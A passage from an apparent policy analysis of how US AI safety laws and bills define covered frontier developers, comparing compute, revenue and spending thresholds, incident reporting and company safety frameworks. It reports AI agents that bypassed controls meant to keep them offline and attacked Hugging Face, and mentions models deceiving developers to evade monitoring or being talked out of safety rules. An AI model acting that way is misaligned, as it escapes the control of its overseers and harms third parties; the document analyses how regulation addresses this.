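The last row means a smaller frontier developer could hide a serious incident without risking one of these fines. The attorney general would have to find another statute, perhaps the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices generally. Even for large developers, the maximum fine of $1 million is modest, at 0.2% of revenue for a company right at the threshold.

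### Revenue measures resources

The revenue test came into SB 53 as an exemption. In a July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a cutoff of $100 million in annual revenue to the compute test, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. By September, when the committee analysed the bill again, the cutoff was $500 million.

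Under the law, "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers, so the revenue cutoff is openly a measure of resources. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if they qualify, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify which companies qualify. These criteria are sensible, but they don't include how well revenue tracks danger.

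SB 53 therefore adds a revenue test to a compute test. Neither tier depends on a company's accident record, the quality of its security or whether its staff know how to run a dangerous experiment. If two frontier developers each have revenue of $600 million and one has let its models escape three times, both have the same duties. The law fines large developers for violating their frameworks, but they write those frameworks themselves, and a violation does not move them into a stricter tier.

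A revenue test is practical because companies already calculate their revenue for their accounts and taxes, and revenue is harder to redefine than the intended purpose of a hiring tool. The law also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a corporation with $50 billion in sales can't make its AI laboratory count as small by putting it in a subsidiary with no income.

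But the test counts all revenue, from any business. A supermarket chain that trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, for about $77 million, would be a large frontier developer. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so an AI company whose revenue rose from $50 million in 2025 to $5 billion in 2026 would stay in the lower tier until January 2027.

Companies below the compute threshold fall outside both tiers, whatever they earn. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the threshold. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, outsiders could hijack those models, or talk them out of their safety rules, far more easily than they could similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The legislature acknowledged this kind of gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller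 companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have since adopted much the same test. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed to replace this spending test with California's figure of $500 million in annual revenue.

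The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), large developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also requires these developers to register by 1 January, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, and the state can act against those that don't. In California, a company works out for itself whether the law covers it, which risks the same "null compliance" as the earlier AI rule in New York. A register lets officials compare the companies listed with those they would expect to see, though it doesn't prevent a company from miscounting its operations.

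Illinois SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of developers' compliance. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope, definitions and core duties. This saves companies from working out three different tests, but a company that the revenue test misses in one state will probably escape the heavier duties in all three.

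In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey defends the common approach. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for light duties but a weaker one for exempting companies with low revenue, since light duties are the ones a small company can most easily meet. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains the shape of the laws more politically. It finds that across the states, up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

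### The first year of SB 53

Few companies are in SB 53's upper tier, but nobody outside can give the exact number. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations is only ten times the EU's, which more than 30 models had passed by June 2025, so the article can't be right that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The article also says that no current model reaches 10^26. If both claims were true, the law would cover only companies that had begun to train a vastly larger model.

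There is a more serious doubt about which models the law covers. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for those models. The duties to publish reports and frameworks apply only to frontier models, which excludes any model below the compute threshold, however capable the model or rich its developer. Adding a revenue test did not fix this, because the test applies only to companies that already meet the compute test.

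Much of what SB 53 required companies to publish was already common practice. The legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, though some reported less consistently than others. The law also accepts the "system cards" that companies commonly release with new models, if these contain the required information. The main change is that a large developer can now be fined for ignoring its framework or misleading the public about it.

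Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives both, must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting in January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies manage the risks and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. The state's part is less developed. The report urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also treats which companies to cover as one of the design choices California is still making. In September 2026,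 Newsom signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to review AI systems, which should help with checking companies' claims.

The hardest test of the reporting duty came in July 2026. According to a complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The agents had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face said the intrusion reached five customer datasets.

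It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report even this, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the *ASSURE Act* (2026) points out. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if there are more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers a test of hacking skills, although such a test is not obviously designed to make a model escape.

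California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

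The size test worked in this case, since OpenAI is on the Brookings list of covered companies, but the definition of a reportable incident fell short. The size test also leaves out a developer's record, so even if Bonta proves all 80 incidents, OpenAI will have the same duties under SB 53 as an equally large developer with none. California can penalise a bad record through the courts, perhaps years later, but SB 53 does not use that record to decide beforehand which developers need closer attention.

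### A laboratory without revenue

Revenue is a poor measure of resources for companies funded by investors. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion, spends $1 billion on a training run, and sells nothing. At the computing price used earlier, that run would reach about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, or 14 times the threshold in SB 53. Money from investors isn't revenue, so unless the laboratory has an affiliate with enough revenue, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

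A laboratory covered by the law that has no more than $500 million in sales and hasn't released a model would have to report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It wouldn't need a safety framework or a transparency report. It also wouldn't have to send the state its assessments of the risks of using its model internally, as a company with more than $500 million in sales would. Internal use is the main way such a laboratory could cause harm, because it may keep its model in-house to automate its own research.

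Lawmakers could close the gap with other measures of size. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines several. Its size condition requires any two of the following:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending;
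- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products.

The laboratory in the example would meet the condition through its fundraising and research spending. A supermarket chain with one expensive model probably would not, since its grocery sales wouldn't count. A test with several measures is harder to game than revenue alone, but also harder to apply, because a private company's valuation can change overnight with a new funding round and somebody has to decide when AI is a "substantial" part of a business.

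### The bills of December 2026

By then Newsom had moved partway back towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that build on this work, both with Bonta's support.

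The first, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would amend SB 53 and change both of its tests. It would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It would also define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The laboratory with no revenue would easily qualify, but the supermarket chain, which spent $77 million, might not.

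The new definition matters more than the old one because AB 1 would require much more of large developers. State-assigned evaluators would work inside these companies. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and report incidents within 24 hours. The definition of an incident would be widened to include losses of control like those of summer 2026.

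Spending is closer than revenue to the activity that creates the risk, but it is easier to manipulate. A company has one figure for its total sales, but it can argue about whether an engineer who works on both a chatbot and a new model is doing "frontier" research. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations for $14 million, and spent little more on research, would be in AB 1's lower tier even if it had repeatedly leaked its customers' data. Evaluators could discover poor safety practices only at companies that spend enough to be in the higher tier.

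SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is more drastic. It would cap the share of computing that leading developers devote to AI that builds better AI, and would make them wait before using new models internally for that purpose. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill's author, state senator Josh Becker, said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes the covered companies as large frontier developers, so five may just be how many companies Becker expects to meet a size test.

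If the final law ranked laboratories by speed, a company's duties would depend on its rivals, and a developer could leave the list without changing anything because a competitor had overtaken it. Officials would also need an agreed measure of speed. In 2026, two obvious candidates, pretraining loss and capability scores, indicated quite different rates of improvement in AI.

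## The proposal to regulate large developers, and the FRONTIER Act

California's laws use a developer's size mainly to exempt smaller companies from rules based on the model. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that a law on frontier AI instead cover any company that spends enough on AI research, whatever models it has trained. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached Congress a year later, combines a similar spending test with a compute test, so it shows how their idea might work in practice.

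Their proposal covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems, which they thought five to ten American firms were building. It leaves narrower software, such as programs that process insurance claims, to other laws.

### Risks that no single model contains

Ball and Ramakrishnan point to dangers that a rule about models would miss. A company might hire someone without proper checks who then sabotages the systems that keep its models under control. The company might secretly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent this. It might also use a model in-house to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the company's other software, staff and trading strategy.

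Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the proposal's examples, a company has a very capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together. Developers also build systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel. Each model may be far below a compute threshold, but that doesn't make the whole system safer than one large model.

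These examples are a good argument for duties that cover a whole company, but a weaker one for choosing the companies by their spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their hybrid statute, with its compute trigger, would bring many of the benefits they want, and say it could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Why they would not start with the model

Their case for a developer-based trigger depends more on how quickly models change. Developers fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to other software, so it is often unclear when a model is new. A law that requires a safety report for every new model therefore has to define which updates count as new models. If it includes minor updates, the company has to file reports about trivial changes, but if it exempts too many, the company can release a much more capable system as an update without filing a report.

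Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the question by making a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems it was training, storing or offering to customers. The company would also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

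A law could instead cover any model that has a clearly dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive its developer. They are wary of this too, because researchers disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. These properties would probably emerge during training, when it is hardest to find out what a model can do. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for these properties.

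Ball and Ramakrishnan object to sorting by use because people who use a model usually can't detect or fix a danger that arose in training. A rule for users would do little about a model that might blackmail them. Rules based on use can also be very broad. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that had a material effect on decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example relies on a very literal reading of the bill, but it shows why "used in hiring" is hard to define.

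Proponents of regulating large developers argue that companies change more slowly than models. New training methods can make a compute threshold obsolete within months, while the list of leading developers changes less often, and legislators without technical training can follow it. Proponents compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail. By contrast, regulators can approve a drug as a product because its manufacturer's later actions rarely make it more dangerous once it has left the factory.

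The comparison with banks fits AI well, because a developer has to keep defending a model after release, such as against people who find new ways around its safety rules. The claim that developers change slowly is only partly right. The same developers may be around for years, but their budgets can grow very quickly, so lawmakers would have to update a spending threshold too. They would know how to update it, because amounts of money are easy to compare.

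### A threshold of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as a typical person, or better. They present the figure as an illustration and say lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

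The words "plans to spend" are useful because they would cover a new laboratory before its first large training run. But planned spending is harder to prove than past spending, and a company could describe some of its research as narrower than it is.

A spending test also exempts small companies and lets a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on a handful of developers. A developer that finds a way to train with fewer operations can escape a compute test, but it stays covered by a spending test if it spends the savings on more research.

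A developer's size can be measured by its users rather than its spending. Ball's own draft statute includes a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year and including affiliates' users. This measures how many people a failure could reach, which spending doesn't. But a company that let only its own researchers use its most powerful model would have no users to count.

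### DeepSeek and the case against size tests

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published three weeks before the paper, advised against generic developer-level thresholds, citing DeepSeek as a counterexample. If a small organisation can build a frontier model, a rule that covers only large companies will miss some of the most important models.

The word "generic" narrows the disagreement, because the report's objection is strongest against tests of head count or total revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on advanced AI, which is much closer to the activity that worries them. Still, their test would cover DeepSeek only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI, which seems unlikely for so small an organisation.

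DeepSeek is as much a problem for compute tests as for spending tests, because its models at the time fell below California's compute threshold. Lowering that threshold would cover more efficient developers, but also many harmless models. The example therefore shows a weakness of any test based on resources and gives little reason to prefer compute over spending.

### Dividing a company to stay small

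A developer could try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Courts can hold the owners of a sham company responsible for what it does, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related firms. Labour law can treat separate companies as a single employer, and banking rules take into account who controls whom. They add that with so few frontier developers, an attempt to evade the rule would be obvious.

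This is a convincing answer to the simplest form of evasion. A regulator would notice if one of the best-known AI companies split into five companies with the same owner. But some of these remedies depend on a judge examining the facts after a dispute has started. Including affiliates in the definition of a covered developer, as California did, is safer because a company then knows in advance that splitting up won't help it avoid regulation.

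The reply works less well when two companies cooperate and neither controls the other. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million on staff and data, while a cloud company that owns 20% of it spends $700 million on computing. Together they have spent $1.3 billion on one project, but neither has passed $1 billion. The paper briefly mentions "related entities acting in concert", and a law that used those words might cover the pair. The regulator would then have to distinguish joint projects from ordinary investments and supply contracts, which is much harder than checking who owns each company.

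### Dangerous models behind the frontier

A second objection is that a size test could come to miss many developers that should be covered. As training gets cheaper, many small developers may be able to build models that help people make biological weapons, even if those models are years behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection, but reply that the leading companies would still need special rules because their models would pose new or greater dangers.

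That is true, but it only shows that regulating large developers would remain necessary, not what to do about everyone else. If only a few smaller firms were building the dangerous models, the two authors would consider a separate developer-based rule for those firms. If many were, they see a possible case for strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would last without close cooperation between countries. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit that they have no very good answer.

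So their reply on subsidiaries mostly succeeds, but they concede the point about smaller developers. How much that matters depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. A spending test covers most of the problem if only a handful of companies can build dangerous models, but if a hundred can, it covers only those that officials were probably already watching.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

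Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill has five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

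The June draft of that broader proposal defined large frontier developers as those with over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the congressional newspaper Roll Call. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions largely matched the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The July bill moved away from those definitions by lowering the revenue threshold and adding a high spending threshold, which brought it closer to the test that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested.

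The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year; register with the government; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
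| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The sums cover the previous 36 months, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones. Any frontier developer that breaks the rules on reports, frameworks and incidents risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million. In California, by contrast, the smaller frontier developers face no fines under SB 53's main chapter.

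The incident rule is also stricter than the one in California's SB 53. Losing control of a frontier model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would be easier to classify than it is under SB 53, if OpenAI's agents ran on a model above the compute threshold.

The registration requirement falls just short of licensing. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid a fee. But the bill lists no grounds for refusing a complete statement. Officials control developers through audits and emergency orders, and registration mainly helps them identify whom to watch.

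### How the money tests work

The thresholds cover 36 months of spending, so the annual rates are a third of the stated figures. A company reaches $1 billion by spending about $333 million a year, a third of the $1 billion a year in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. The top tier begins at about $3.3 billion a year, more than three times the rate in their example.

The bill recalculates the totals on the first day of every month, so it covers fast-growing companies quickly. Suppose a company with enough revenue spends nothing on AI before January 2028, then spends $100 million a month. By the end of October it has spent $1 billion, so on 1 November it becomes a large frontier developer and has 90 days to publish its framework. A test based on the previous calendar year would not cover it until January 2029. The long window also prevents a company from leaving the tier by cutting its spending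 for a year, because the earlier spending still counts.

The revenue conditions are harder to defend. The laboratory in the earlier example, which spent $1 billion on a training run and sold nothing, would still be in the lowest tier. To move up, it would need only $50 million in sales over three years, an average of less than $17 million a year. Most companies with a popular product would meet that threshold.

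The problem also affects the top tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI development over three years and earned $3 billion would not need a licensed verifier because its revenue is below $5 billion, even though it could afford an assessment. Replacing "both" with "either" in the definition would cover this laboratory, but it would also cover rich companies that spend little on AI but once trained a frontier model.

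The bill counts spending on AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", however the company records it. This prevents a company from hiding the cost of a data centre by spreading it over ten years. Money spent on safety tests also brings a developer closer to the stricter rules. This effect is probably small, since computing costs far more than testing, but the bill could remove it by leaving out security and evaluation.

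Unlike the sample statute, the bill also counts AI spending outside frontier research. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software and trained one general-purpose model above 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer. Officials therefore don't have to decide which engineers do "frontier" work, but the bill covers a few companies whose main AI business is something else.

### Affiliates and the sale of models

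The bill adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so a developer should not be able to avoid regulation by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. But the definition of an affiliate covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", while laws on this subject usually mention direct control as well. Read literally, this definition might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, and courts might not apply the wording literally, but Congress should fix it before companies rely on it.

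A company that only buys a finished frontier model might have none of the bill's ordinary duties, because the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Officials would still learn of a sale by a large frontier developer, which must update its registration when it transfers ownership of a frontier model.

Under the emergency powers, the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helped the company get around it. Unless it stated otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives time limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, renewable only if the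 Secretary makes a new finding.

### Licensed verifiers

In the middle tier, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, although the bill requires federal officials to set minimum standards. The top tier, which covers only very large developers, adds a maturity test in which a licensed "independent verification organisation" must judge whether the company's framework, governance and safety measures are good enough.

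The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks called for it. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to correct any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, so a developer's record plays a small part in the bill. Two very large developers start with the same duties, but one that loses control of a model can expect closer supervision. A smaller developer with a worse record would not get a licensed verifier at all, because that requirement depends first on size.

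The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That standard could allow a considerable risk of disaster if the expected benefits were large enough, and estimates of both are guesses. The bill also leaves unclear how far a company must act on criticism. It fines companies for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access or misleading officials, but not for simply rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrections become mandatory, so the strength of the requirement would depend largely on that official.

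The developer chooses its verifier, so it may be tempted to choose a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with licences, rules on conflicts of interest and a requirement that verifiers be independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable correction. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be their main incentive to be strict.

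### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them. This would protect startups from a regulator who wants to cover more companies without asking Congress, and would let the revenue and spending thresholds keep up with inflation.

It is a poor fit for compute because improvements in algorithms, which the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider, call for a lower threshold. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028. The Under Secretary could recognise that such models were dangerous and still have no power to cover them.

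The problem has already begun, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A company that has trained one larger model remains a frontier developer, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models, and it can release the others without a report. A laboratory that had never passed 10^26 would be outside all three tiers, however much it spent, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. The FRONTIER Act makes the compute test a condition for every tier, so it loses much of the advantage of classifying by developer.

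The FRONTIER Act also falls short of the company-wide rules in the proposal. Its list of critical incidents includes the theft of a model's weights but not of a training method. Its transparency reports depend on whether a model is new or substantially modified, which is the distinction the proposal was meant to avoid. The Under Secretary would have six months to write criteria for that distinction. The bill's regular reports on internal use are closer to the proposal's approach.

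States would have little room to fill these gaps. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Much of California's AB 1, with its lower threshold of 10^25 operations, would probably be preempted too. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

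In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, also objected to how many state laws the Great American AI Act would override. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that this override would make it do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act overrides state laws only on the subjects it regulates. That is a fairer exchange, but the bill's threshold can only rise, which adds risk because only Congress could then extend these duties to more efficient developers.

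### Progress in Congress

The bill progressed slowly after its introduction. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal when a rival draft leaked in October. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of the session on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then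 have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

The rival draft came from Anthropic, which had been circulating it to lawmakers. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and described the draft as the company's June policy framework translated into legislative language.

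Anthropic (2026) proposed a two-part test for which developers to cover. A covered developer must build models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no revenue would be covered once that spending passed $1 billion, and a supermarket's grocery sales wouldn't count toward the revenue threshold. The spending criterion and the limit to AI revenue both improve on the FRONTIER Act.

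David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the draft for setting its compute threshold at 10^25. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

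On its own, a threshold of 10^25 would cover startups. Many venture-backed companies can afford that much computing, which costs roughly $7 million at the price used earlier, and the number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. But the draft could call a model "frontier" without imposing duties on every company that trains one. If it keeps the money test from the June framework, a startup that spends $20 million a year and earns $5 million is exempt, and Sacks's objection applies only to companies that are already large. The objection is serious if the draft dropped that test.

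Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would reassure startups, but it would also exclude most of Anthropic's own recent models. Combining a lower compute threshold with a financial test is a better way to protect small companies, because the law could still cover efficient models from rich developers. This combination would still miss a careless startup with a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

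Safety advocates had different complaints, mostly about the draft's requirements and how the government could enforce them. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the criticism had put the company on the defensive. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would require outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

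The draft would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not issuing an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first, and the developer could then challenge it. Cimino defended a meaningful role for the courts as a protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power.

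Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the use of AI to automate AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought rules about individual models would miss risks of this kind. But the draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model, and it overrides state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino promised clearer language on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

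## AI companies' own safety frameworks

The largest AI developers began sorting their models by danger before any law required it. They do this in published safety frameworks. California now requires large developers to write and follow such frameworks, but each company chooses its own standards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

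AI companies' safety frameworks classify models mainly by measured capability. A company names a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold that describes what a model would have to do to make the disaster much more likely. The company then tests its new models and adds safeguards to any that reach the threshold. In principle, this works better than counting the operations used in training, because it can identify a small model with a dangerous skill and exempt a huge one without it.

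### The thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

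OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets similar thresholds. A model is rated "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create dangerous new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with California and EU law, but said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

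Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model would reach the biological level if its help would let people with low or moderate resources cause severe additional harm. The company also sets lower alert thresholds and studies a model more closely when it reaches one.

Nobody can test any of these descriptions directly, because that would mean helping someone make a weapon. Companies use substitutes, such as exam questions, harmless laboratory problems and exercises in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about a real attack.

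### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and treated it as having reached the lower threshold without establishing that it had. In its public summaries of its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" placed above the threshold. For Mythos 5.1, released the same month, the company admitted that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

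The lower threshold therefore works as a precaution. Anthropic applied the safeguards once it could no longer rule out the danger, and it also applied them to later models of similar ability. The safeguards include classifiers (separate AI programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model.

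Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold. Experts who tested it found the same weaknesses as in Mythos 5.1. The model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users without expertise didn't notice.

The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November was similar, but the model was more useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence. Participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involved rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 in the rare earths task said they could not have finished in time without the model.

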